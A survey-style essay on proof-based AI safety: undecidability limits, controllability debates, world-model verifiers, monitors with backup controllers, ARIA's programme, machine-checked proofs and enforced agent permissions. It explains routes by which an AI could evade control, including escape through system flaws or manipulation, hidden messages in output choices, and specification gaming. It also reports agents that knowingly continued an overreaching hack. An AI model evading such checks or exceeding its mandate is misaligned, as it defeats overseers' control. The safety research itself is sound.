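These proofs assume unlimited memory or outputs of unlimited length, and real systems have neither. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that an ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation. If its input has L bits, somebody could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and check every answer. Amer and colleagues accept that an exact guard exists for any model whose replies have a maximum length. The guard could be a table that marks every possible reply as forbidden or permitted.

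The table is far too large to build. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each extra token multiplies the number of possible replies by 100,000. The times below assume a computer that checks a billion billion (10^18) replies a second.

| Length of reply | Possible replies | Time to check them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 tokens | 10^25 | 116 days |
| 7 tokens | 10^35 | 3 billion years |
| 20 tokens | 10^100 | 3 × 10^74 years |
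| 1,000 tokens | 10^5,000 | 3 × 10^4,974 years |

If a computer could test every possible reply up to a given length, one a million times faster could extend that length by only one token in the same time. Most possible replies are gibberish, but excluding them wouldn't help much. If only ten continuations made sense at each point, there would still be 10^1,000 sensible replies of 1,000 tokens.

Some entries would also be hard to fill in. A program that tests Goldbach's conjecture takes only a few lines, so even a table of quite short replies would include it. Anyone filling in its entry would first have to settle the conjecture, unless the policy covered only what programs do within a time limit.

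Checking a program can be hard even when its memory is limited. A program with 1,000 bytes of memory can be in about 10^2,408 states. Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always right needs a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of states.

A cleverer method might avoid checking every case, as branch and bound does for small networks, but it can't be fast for every system. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews such results, including the NP-completeness of network verification. Ball and colleagues, for example, constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, so it applies to filters that must finish in a reasonable time on real computers. Großmann acknowledges that general results of this kind concern the worst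 case and don't show that every restricted system is hard to check.

The finite-system objection is correct but of little practical use to developers. The proof that exact checking is impossible does not apply to finite systems, but exactly checking an arbitrary one would still take more computation than anyone could carry out.

### Proofs about one program

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is safe. We can still prove that some particular programs are safe. For example, if a program only prints "Thank you" and stops, we can prove from its code that it will never send an email.

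Developers can also choose programs that are easy to prove safe. Melo and colleagues suggest starting from components with a proven property and joining them only in ways that preserve it, which yields an unlimited number of systems with that property. Software such as the seL4 kernel can be verified because its developers wrote it with a proof in mind.

Pérez-Acle finds that a gatekeeper can use this approach only if software can recognise a class of programs that includes everything the gatekeeper must allow and nothing forbidden. The charity might approve only programs that fill in a standard letter with a name and an amount. It would reject countless other safe programs, but it doesn't need them.

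Not every safe program can be proved safe. For any formal system of mathematics, one can write a program that searches the system's proofs for a contradiction and leaks the bank details if it finds one. If the system is consistent, the program is harmless. But Gödel proved that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so such a system can't prove this program safe. Engineers can easily avoid writing such a program. A large trained network is a harder case, because nobody built it from proven parts. The theorems don't rule out a useful proof about the network, but they don't help find one either.

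Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricted programs do not help here, because a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would have to be able to simulate any program and take the state of the world as input. That ability makes its behaviour undecidable in general, but some rules may still be enforceable. For example, a web browser runs whatever programs websites send it, so nobody can predict everything it will display, but the operating system can still deny it access to a particular file.

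### Is advanced AI uncontrollable in principle?

The strongest claim in this debate is that no method could ever control a sufficiently advanced AI. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that "advanced AI can't be fully controlled" and that the best anyone can hope for is safer AI. *Fundamental Controllability Limits* (Ellen) describes a research programme to look for proofs that no AGI could remain safe in the long term. These claims go well beyond the theorems and need further premises.

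These arguments assume that future systems will resemble the worst case. Yampolskiy analyses a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that anyone who could control it could also control any easier system. But failing to control the hardest system would not show that easier ones are uncontrollable, and Yampolskiy agrees that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. The claim therefore depends on a forecast that people will eventually build the hardest kind. Ellen's programme builds this premise into its definition of AGI, which includes an irreducible possibility of self-modification. Under that definition, a very capable system whose code only its developers could change would not count as AGI.

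These arguments also hold only if control depends on prediction. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. Even if that is right, people can stop or limit many things they can't predict, as they do with the monitor on the charity's email. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs Yampolskiy's answer from an interview, which is that a self-modifying system can always store parts of its code outside itself, beyond the reach of any guarantee. Whether it can do so depends on what it is connected to. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that to escape at all, a system would have to find a flaw, obtain the means to exploit it and act before anyone responded, and that each of these depends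 on how people have built the system. The paper concedes that an AI might get round physical barriers by manipulating people.

The standard of success matters just as much. Yampolskiy holds that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where human extinction is possible, and in the interview compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. In Ellen's programme, "long term" means for ever in theory and over a thousand years in practice. A steady 0.1% annual risk of disaster leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding one for a thousand years. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. The perpetual-motion comparison holds only if risk can't keep falling fast enough to limit the total.

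*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines a gate that reviews each change a system proposes to itself. The gate must keep the total risk finite while continuing to let useful changes through. For the risk budgets the paper considers practical, a gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe can't do both indefinitely, but one that verifies each change can, and it lets improvements through at a steady rate. If this result holds for real systems, it is a reason to work on proofs, and it counts against the view that every form of control must eventually fail.

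Yampolskiy quotes the best-known reply, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. The claim that safe AI is impossible covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has proved the control problem solvable either. That is true, but it leaves the question open. The theorems don't establish that advanced AI is uncontrollable in principle.

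The practical worry is stronger than the theoretical one. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident this year involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents recognised that the attack went beyond what people had intended but continued it, although no theorem made this unavoidable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control gradually, and to systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

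## Checking actions against a formal model of the world

A gatekeeper can check an AI system's proposed actions one at a time, even though no program can judge every other program correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues built much of their 2024 proposal, guaranteed safe AI, around such checks. When an AI system suggests an action, separate software works out what the action could lead to and blocks it unless the results are acceptable. The proposal also covers proofs about a whole AI system before anyone uses it. For large models, checking suggested actions is more realistic, because no present method can verify the network that produces them.

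### The three parts

The check needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model | The current situation and a proposed action | Everything that could happen next, with probabilities where they are known |
| Safety specification | A possible course of events | Whether it is acceptable |
| Verifier | The proposed action, the world model and the specification | A proof that the action is acceptable, a limit on the chance that it isn't, or no answer |

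Without a world model, a specification can cover only a system's outputs, not their consequences. The charity could require that no outgoing email contain an account number, and software could check this by reading the email. But checking a rule that no donor may lose money because of an email requires a model of what donors and fraudsters do with emails.

The approach works best when the world is easier to describe than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. A referee can apply those rules without understanding why a player chose a move.

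"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI's training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings people cannot interpret. Level 2 is a machine-learned collection of cause-and-effect models, which people can test against established scientific ones. At level 3, experts have audited the whole model, and at level 4, the model has been proved to be a valid simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the safety property holds in every possible world. One system can mix levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

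The verifier can also vary in strength, from ad hoc tests to a short proof that people can read, as on the scale from 0 to 10.

### A tank that must not exceed 50 degrees

Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a water tank that is at 40 degrees and must never exceed 50. According to the world model, each heating step adds between 2 and 5 degrees, and the tank gets no warmer while the heater is off. The verifier adds up the smallest and largest possible rises.

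| Heating steps in the plan | Lowest final temperature | Highest final temperature | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42 | 45 | Approve |
| 2 | 44 | 50 | Approve |
| 3 | 46 | 55 | Refuse |

Three steps might not overheat the tank, despite the refusal. If each step adds 3 degrees, three steps would bring the tank to 49. The model's range is deliberately wide enough to include whatever the tank might do, but the model doesn't predict where in that range the temperature will fall. Researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation.

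A model that put every rise at exactly 3 degrees would be more precise, but it would allow three steps, and on a day when each step adds 4 degrees, the tank would reach 52. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, distinguishes precision from accuracy in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 can be accurate without being precise, and safety depends on accuracy.

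The range from 2 to 5 also has no probabilities attached, so the verifier has to allow for a rise of 5 degrees at every step, even if such rises are rare. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by listing what a person might do and requiring an action to be safe in every case. A self-driving car would then need a plan that is safe whether a pedestrian waits or steps into the road. A longer list makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but the verifier can approve fewer actions. If the charity's model allowed donors to do anything with a letter, its agent could never send one.

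A cautious verifier rules out fewer useful plans if the system can read the thermometer between steps. One example is the rule "heat for one more step whenever the tank is at 45 degrees or below". No such step can take the tank past 50. Each step also adds at least 2 degrees, so the tank will be above 45 after at most three steps. The verifier can approve this rule even though it rejected a fixed plan of three steps.

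The rule solves what Ammann calls a reach-avoid problem, in which a system must reach a goal while avoiding forbidden states. Without the goal, the AI could satisfy the specification by never switching the heater on.

The model itself may be wrong. Suppose the chance that a step falls outside the range is at most ε. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a plan of n steps which is safe according to the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

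(1 − ε)^n

The same compounding makes long tasks risky for agents. It is a reason to prefer short plans. The paper suggests approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass the check again or switch to a safe mode.

Engineers also have to estimate ε. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 recorded heating steps, all within the range, to show with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.1%. That bound holds only if the tank keeps behaving as it did in the records. The proof therefore moves the testing from the AI to the tank. This helps because the same model of the tank can serve for every AI that controls it, while each new AI would otherwise need its own tests.

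### A monitor and a backup controller

Suppose the verifier has approved two steps, and the first heats the tank by 7 degrees. The thermometer now reads 47, although the model allowed only 42 to 45. The tank hasn't overheated, but the proof that the second step is safe no longer applies, because an ordinary rise of 5 degrees would take the tank to 52.

A runtime monitor compares each reading with the predicted range. At 47 degrees, it transfers control from the AI to a simple backup controller, which switches the heater off.

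The backup is easy to prove correct because it does only one thing. Engineers have to show that the tank gets no warmer with the heater off and so stays at or below 47. To prove that the AI is always right, they would have to show that a network with perhaps billions of parameters chooses safely after every possible series of readings. That proof would also depend on the range from 2 to 5, which has just turned out to be wrong.

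Ammann describes a design based on this idea, called the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple one. The software checks whether the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety, rather than whether the advanced controller will always keep it safe. This check has to look only about two steps ahead. If the advanced controller is about to take the system beyond the point of recovery, the simple one takes over.

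The backup can tolerate larger errors when the tank starts further from the limit. At 40 degrees, it can intervene in time if no single step adds more than 10 degrees, and the cap on the heater's power may be enough to guarantee that. At 45 degrees, it can't tolerate any step larger than the model allows. Permitting heating only at 43 degrees or below would protect against another 7-degree step. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car example, the backup likewise has a smaller specification and a world model that assumes less.

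A step that added 11 degrees would take the tank from 40 to 51 before anyone read the thermometer. Monitoring helps only if errors become visible before they do damage, so it doesn't protect against sending an email to the wrong person.

Switching the system off isn't always safe either. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup has to be able to bring the car to a safe stop. A surgical robot halfway through an operation would need a far more elaborate backup, and proving that the backup works could be as hard as the original problem.

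A capable AI might also misuse the freedom the gatekeeper leaves it. If 1,000 heating schedules pass the check, the AI's choice among them can carry a hidden message of about 10 bits. In a reply, Ammann suggests requiring a second proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline to, which conveys at most one bit. For heating schedules, designers could ensure there is only one correct answer by asking for the cheapest schedule and adding a rule for ties. This is much harder for a letter or a computer program, which can take countless acceptable forms. For those, Ammann would settle for limiting how much information the choice can carry.

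### Writing the specification

The specification for the tank is one line long. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7, again by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The examples on the right show what each level might mean for the charity.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example for the charity's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | The agent answers emails as it sees fit |
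| 1 | The intuitions of human judges | Staff read a sample of replies and say whether they are happy with them |
| 2 | Ordinary language that an AI interprets | "Respect donors' privacy", with a language model as the judge |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few simple properties | No email contains an account number |
| 4 | Formal logic that uses trained networks to recognise some concepts | No email gives a personal detail to anyone but its owner, where a network decides what is a personal detail |
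| 5 | Many small parts that an AI writes and people audit | Hundreds of checked rules about names, gifts, relatives and wills |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for a comprehensive property | A complete formal definition of confidentiality |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context | The same specification would serve for any task |

Engineers routinely write level 3 rules for drones, robots and medical devices. Applying a rule to a whole machine instead of one of its parts can help. For example, nobody can define exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but engineers can require that a car never touches a pedestrian.

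The difficulty grows quickly when the rule concerns people. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Suppose it suggests ibuprofen to a user with a headache. This is good advice for most people but dangerous for someone with a stomach ulcer. To predict the result, a world model would have to include the user's medical history, which the chatbot may not know, and whether the user will read the packet.

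Specifying what counts as harm is the hardest part of the scheme, because better science, or even perfect prediction, wouldn't settle the question. Every painkiller carries some risk, so a ban on any added risk would rule them all out. Refusing to answer can also leave a person worse off. For other advice, such as whether to leave a partner, reasonable people may disagree about whether the result was harmful even after they know what happened.

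The designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful. They would no longer need the user's medical history, but they would need a reliable way to read a large network's beliefs, and none exists.

They could also choose a substitute that is easier to check, such as a ban on naming a dose. This might prevent most harmful advice in ordinary conversations, but an AI trained to be as helpful as possible could obey the rule and still write "twice the amount on the packet". Dalrymple and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system it governs is good at planning.

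Learning the specification from people's behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because different preferences can lead to the same behaviour. A donor who never opens the charity's newsletter may dislike it or read it on the website instead. According to the paper, this ambiguity would remain for most sources of data, even if the data were unlimited.

A more promising method is to choose a rule that is stricter than necessary. For example, the chatbot could quote only from leaflets that doctors have approved for the general public. It would then withhold a lot of good advice, and people could still misapply what they read, but software can check whether a sentence appears in a leaflet.

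Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what a system should aim for, so this difficulty isn't peculiar to theirs. This is only partly convincing, because developers can train a chatbot on human ratings of individual answers without defining harm, whereas a proof needs that definition first. The paper's own examples also need much more work. Its specification for a medical agent, for instance, is precise diagnosis and effective treatment, which states the goal but gives a verifier nothing to check.

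### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

Andrew Dickson, the critic of zero-risk promises, starts from the fact that proofs are about symbols, not the world. For example, engineers had a guarantee about the software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but it didn't cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the lander's computer.

Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect. Her answer, as in the tank example, is to make the model cautious and have a monitor ready in case the model fails. She also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people.

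The robot is weak evidence for guarantees, since nobody has proved a limit on the error of the three springs, as Ammann herself acknowledges. It shows that a rough model can be useful, but not that the model is sound. Dickson is right that a proof alone cannot establish that a real tank never gains more than 5 degrees in a step, but this objection applies to every other method too. As Dalrymple and colleagues argue, any plan for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world, and writing a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so other people can challenge them.

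Dickson also objects that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. In Dickson's view, predicting whether a new virus would be dangerous requires simulating an entire human body, molecule by molecule.

Ammann answers that a cautious model only has to show whether a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, which is an easier question. If they can't, the virus can't infect people. Software could model how each protein of the virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius, and pass the virus only if no pair lets it in. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, just as the verifier rejected a plan that might have left the tank at 49 degrees.

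This reply refutes the claim that only a simulation of the whole body would be enough. It doesn't show that the machine can be made safe soon, and Ammann concedes that her fuller plan for screening DNA is too hard for current technology. The check also covers only one way of doing harm. DNA can carry the instructions for a poison, or for a virus that attacks crops. The gatekeeper that Dalrymple and colleagues describe is meant to stop toxic chemicals as well as pathogens, so it would need a separate model for each way of doing harm.

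Human behaviour is harder still, and Ammann largely agrees with Dickson about this. She thinks her approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. It is also less suitable when the result depends on what particular individuals do. She thinks it is more promising for electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and individual differences tend to average out.

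Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that people should be able to build a good world model. Many scenarios in which people lose control of AI assume that it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which it could do only in a world predictable enough to model. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a verifier needs limits that hold for every plan it approves, whereas an attacker needs only one plan that works. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a network that nobody can read.

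The third objection is a lack of data. Dickson argues that even with perfect laws, predictions about the world require detailed measurements of the initial conditions, which nobody has for most threats. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same problem in a footnote. Nobody can tell from physics alone whether a molecule is poisonous, since that depends on facts about human cells.

Ammann replies that only exact predictions require complete measurements, and that a range is enough to check a limit. If the tank's thermometer may be wrong by up to 1 degree, a reading of 40 means anything from 39 to 41. One heating step then gives a range of 41 to 46, which the verifier can still approve. Two steps give 43 to 51, so the verifier now has to refuse them.

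Poor data therefore make a guarantee less useful without making it false. How much less useful depends on the system. In the tank, an error of 1 degree at the start is still 1 degree after ten steps. In a chaotic system, small differences grow rapidly, and an error that doubles at each step would be over 1,000 times larger after ten. Ammann restricts her claims to fields that chaos doesn't dominate, which answers the objection for a power grid over the next few minutes but not for the weather next month.

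Dickson also doubts that AI will help in time, because although it may become good at finding proofs, much of the difficulty lies in writing the model and the specification. Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts with those as well, for instance by producing surprising cases that a draft specification would allow. Later experience supports both to some extent. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann describes rapid progress in machine-written proofs about software but says that getting the specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

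Neither of them expects anyone to prove that a chatbot will never misinform people, and both see uses for proofs about software. They disagree about machines that act on the physical world, such as drones and DNA synthesisers, and only working examples are likely to settle the disagreement.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to produce such examples with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple's direction. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers.

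The original plan had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would develop languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. A single non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Other teams would test the gatekeeper on problems such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams had joined the third part, two of them led from Oxford.

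ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in November 2025. Up to five teams were to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million, according to the programme's funding page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The latest AI models had repeatedly exceeded Dalrymple's expectations, and many of the abilities that the money was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't end the work at once, Dalrymple quickly agreed to stop.

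The agency then dropped the second phase of applications to physical systems but let the existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, attributes the decision to rapid progress in AI. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI than a general chat service. That hope depended on the possibility that the most dangerous AI would not become openly available, which ARIA concluded was no longer realistic. A proof about a model behind a gatekeeper does much less for public safety if anyone can use an equally capable model without one.

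Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Ammann set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The £18 million has gone to the tools. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society's essential systems harder to attack or break.

The main application is cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code that runs on millions of Android devices and software to contain AI agents. ARIA's call for proposals closed in July 2026, so these teams have had little time to produce results.

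The approach suits cybersecurity because the world model can be smaller. ARIA argues that an attack that consists only of sending data to a computer has a limited number of ways in. The model has to describe the code, hardware and network, but not a human body or a crowd. Even this model can leave something out, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

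Work on more general models continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists mathematicians who are designing a common language for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proofs. Several of their projects have finished. The work is meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the language. In Ammann's plan, a specification in this language could limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Somebody would still have to decide which outcomes are harmful and how much risk is acceptable, and part of the programme studies how the people affected could have a say.

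The physical applications have made less visible progress. One team is studying how medicines get from factories to patients. ARIA reports that the team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the supply chain and identified promising uses, which it is working with companies to build and test. This is sensible groundwork, but the team doesn't yet have an AI whose decisions pass through a gatekeeper in a working business.

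The programme's history is therefore weak evidence about whether the architecture can work. ARIA cancelled the machine learning for reasons other than a gatekeeper failing, and it gave up the larger physical trials that could have shown one succeeding. The revised plan still includes the design from the tank, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup whose combined behaviour engineers can certify. It also keeps open one of Dickson's questions, how an outsider can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann has not decided whether to fund another round of applications before then.

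## Checked outputs and enforced permissions

A proof about a heater depends on a model of the tank. Developers can also get guarantees by accepting only outputs that a small, trusted program has checked, or by using ordinary software to limit what an agent can do. Both methods need much less knowledge of the world, and neither requires anyone to understand the network.

### Trusting the checker instead of the author

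Suppose a language model outputs the claim that 8,051 is not prime. Someone who knows nothing about the model has little reason to believe it. If the output also includes the factorisation 8,051 = 83 × 97, they can verify the claim with one multiplication. Finding the factors may take a long search, but checking them takes seconds, and the check works whether they came from good reasoning or a lucky guess.

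Lean, a programming language for mathematics, allows proofs to be checked automatically. The author, human or AI, writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing these proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. If the kernel is correct, a proof it accepts guarantees that the theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the model will find a proof of the next theorem.

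Retrying until a checker accepts an answer is safe only if the checker is very good. Suppose a model is right in one attempt out of 100 and keeps trying until a judge accepts its answer. The judge accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. A language model used as a judge has this weakness. Lean's kernel doesn't make random mistakes, but it can have bugs, and a model that makes thousands of attempts may trigger one by chance. Kleppmann was slightly too confident in calling it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past such a checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has since had a soundness bug, the kind that can let an invalid proof through. Running important proofs through a second, separately written kernel reduces the risk,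 unless both have the same flaw.

### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with Lean code. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

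None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, as Xena points out, so no checker had approved a false proof. The withdrawals are also poor evidence that checking works, because all three stem from a single mistake, and a random mistake would more likely than not fall among the 55% of manuscripts without Lean code. OpenAI had warned in the release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

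Even when a manuscript has Lean code, the code may not cover its main result. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but somebody who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that it does.

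Code that appears to state the right theorem may actually state something else. "Every whole number that is both even and odd is greater than a million" has a valid proof, which Lean would correctly accept, because there are no such numbers. When a theorem has twenty technical conditions, people can fail to notice that nothing satisfies them all. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena reported that the tests needed for AI-written Lean code had still not been done systematically.

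*Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes an Anthropic project in which Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem. Lean checked the proof, and a separate comparator program confirmed that it proved the intended statement, so people have to judge only the statement and its definitions. That is easy for Fermat's theorem, which fits on one line and uses only whole numbers and powers, but few statements about software are as short.

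### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Programmers often look for security flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries, which other programs use as components. Even a year of fuzzing without a crash does not prove that a program has no flaws, because an untested input could still expose one.

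Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, turned such tests into proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program exits normally without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code). They cover every input under 64 MB at 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

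A proof can cover every possible input because it reasons about the code instead of running it. Suppose a program copies a donor's name, one character at a time, into a space with room for 100. If it never checks the length, a name of 101 characters overwrites whatever is stored next to that space. This is a memory-safety error, and attackers can use such errors to take over a computer. If the program first refuses any name longer than 100 characters, the copying can be proved safe. Before each copy, the number of characters already copied is less than the length of the name, and that length is at most 100, so the next character fits, whatever the name is. Without the length check, the programmer can't prove that the length is at most 100, and that missing step shows where the bug is.

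Claude's attempts at proofs exposed bugs in the same way. OpenNET's Russian account, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overflow a buffer in memory. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the proof applies only to the repaired version, not to the old one that some people may still be running.

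The proofs total about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. According to OpenNET, a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. No person could review that much, but human review of the proofs is unnecessary if the checker and the specification are sound.

These guarantees have several limits.

- They cover only what a program does when a fuzz test calls it through one of the 239 entry points. Another program may call the same library differently.
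- They apply to programs that do one thing at a time, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most computers that run these libraries have other processors.
- A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A decompression library that turned every file into a row of zeros could pass.

Some of these limits are already easing. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, matches the published standard, a much stronger property than not crashing. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about the complete run of a Linux program on x86, a type of processor that is harder to model and far more widely used. Leip believes it is the first such proof to be published. Like Anthropic's proofs, it concerns the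 compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

Claude's proofs are usually compared with those for seL4, a verified microkernel. *CSLib* (2026) reports that the seL4 proofs took over 20 person-years and about 480,000 lines of specification and proof. The effort was worthwhile, since a drone running seL4 withstood six weeks of attacks by an expert team. Claude's proofs are about 375 times as long, but length is a poor measure of what they establish. The seL4 proofs show that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of Claude's show only that programs don't crash. It is fair to conclude that proving narrow properties of existing software no longer takes years of expert work. Proving that a large system does everything it should takes more work, and someone still has to write down what it should do.

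### When AI also writes the specification

In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of formal-methods experts that raises a concern about AI-written specifications. If one model writes a program, its specification and the proof, the same misunderstanding can appear in all three, and the proof will still pass the checker.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) similarly argues that a proof about a translation of code applies to the code itself only if the translation is faithful. It discusses a popular example in which Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to translate a set of software tools into Lean and got 16 batches of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and object only to the idea that such a run shows the code to be correct.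 Their company sells verification, so it benefits when customers think specifications need experts, but the OpenAI manuscripts support their argument.

Language models have done badly at turning plain language into formal rules in at least one careful test. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for agents. On one benchmark, models translated descriptions into PDDL, a language that planning software uses to represent actions, the conditions they require and the goals they serve. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues note that such translations usually follow the grammar of the formal language, so software accepts them. If a plan were verified against a wrong translation, the proof would be valid but would apply to a different problem.

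The 123 libraries mostly didn't have this problem, because software derived their specifications from existing fuzz tests. The charity has no such tests for privacy. If a model drafts the charity's rules, staff could ask for twenty emails that the draft would allow and twenty that it would block, and look for surprises. They would catch many mistakes without reading a formula, but a sample of forty emails can miss an important case.

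### Taking away the channel

The prompt for the charity's agent includes the sentence "Never disclose a donor's details to anyone else". The model reads this instruction as text, along with the donors' emails. The instruction makes replies that disclose those details less likely, but not impossible. A fraudster's email, which the model also reads as text, may make such replies likely again.

A permission is different because software outside the model enforces it. The agent can only request that an email be sent, and that software can block the request. If the software has no tool for sending data out, nobody outside will receive donors' bank details even if the model writes out every one. This holds for every prompt and every random draw, whether or not anyone knows why the model wrote them. It also holds for a more capable model, unless that model finds another way to send data out.

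| Limit on the agent | What it guarantees, if the software works | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No access to bank details | The agent never retrieves them from the database | It can reveal names, addresses and gifts |
| No tool that sends data out | Its drafts reach only the staff | A member of staff may send a bad draft |
| Emails only to addresses on file | No email goes to a stranger | One donor may receive another's details |

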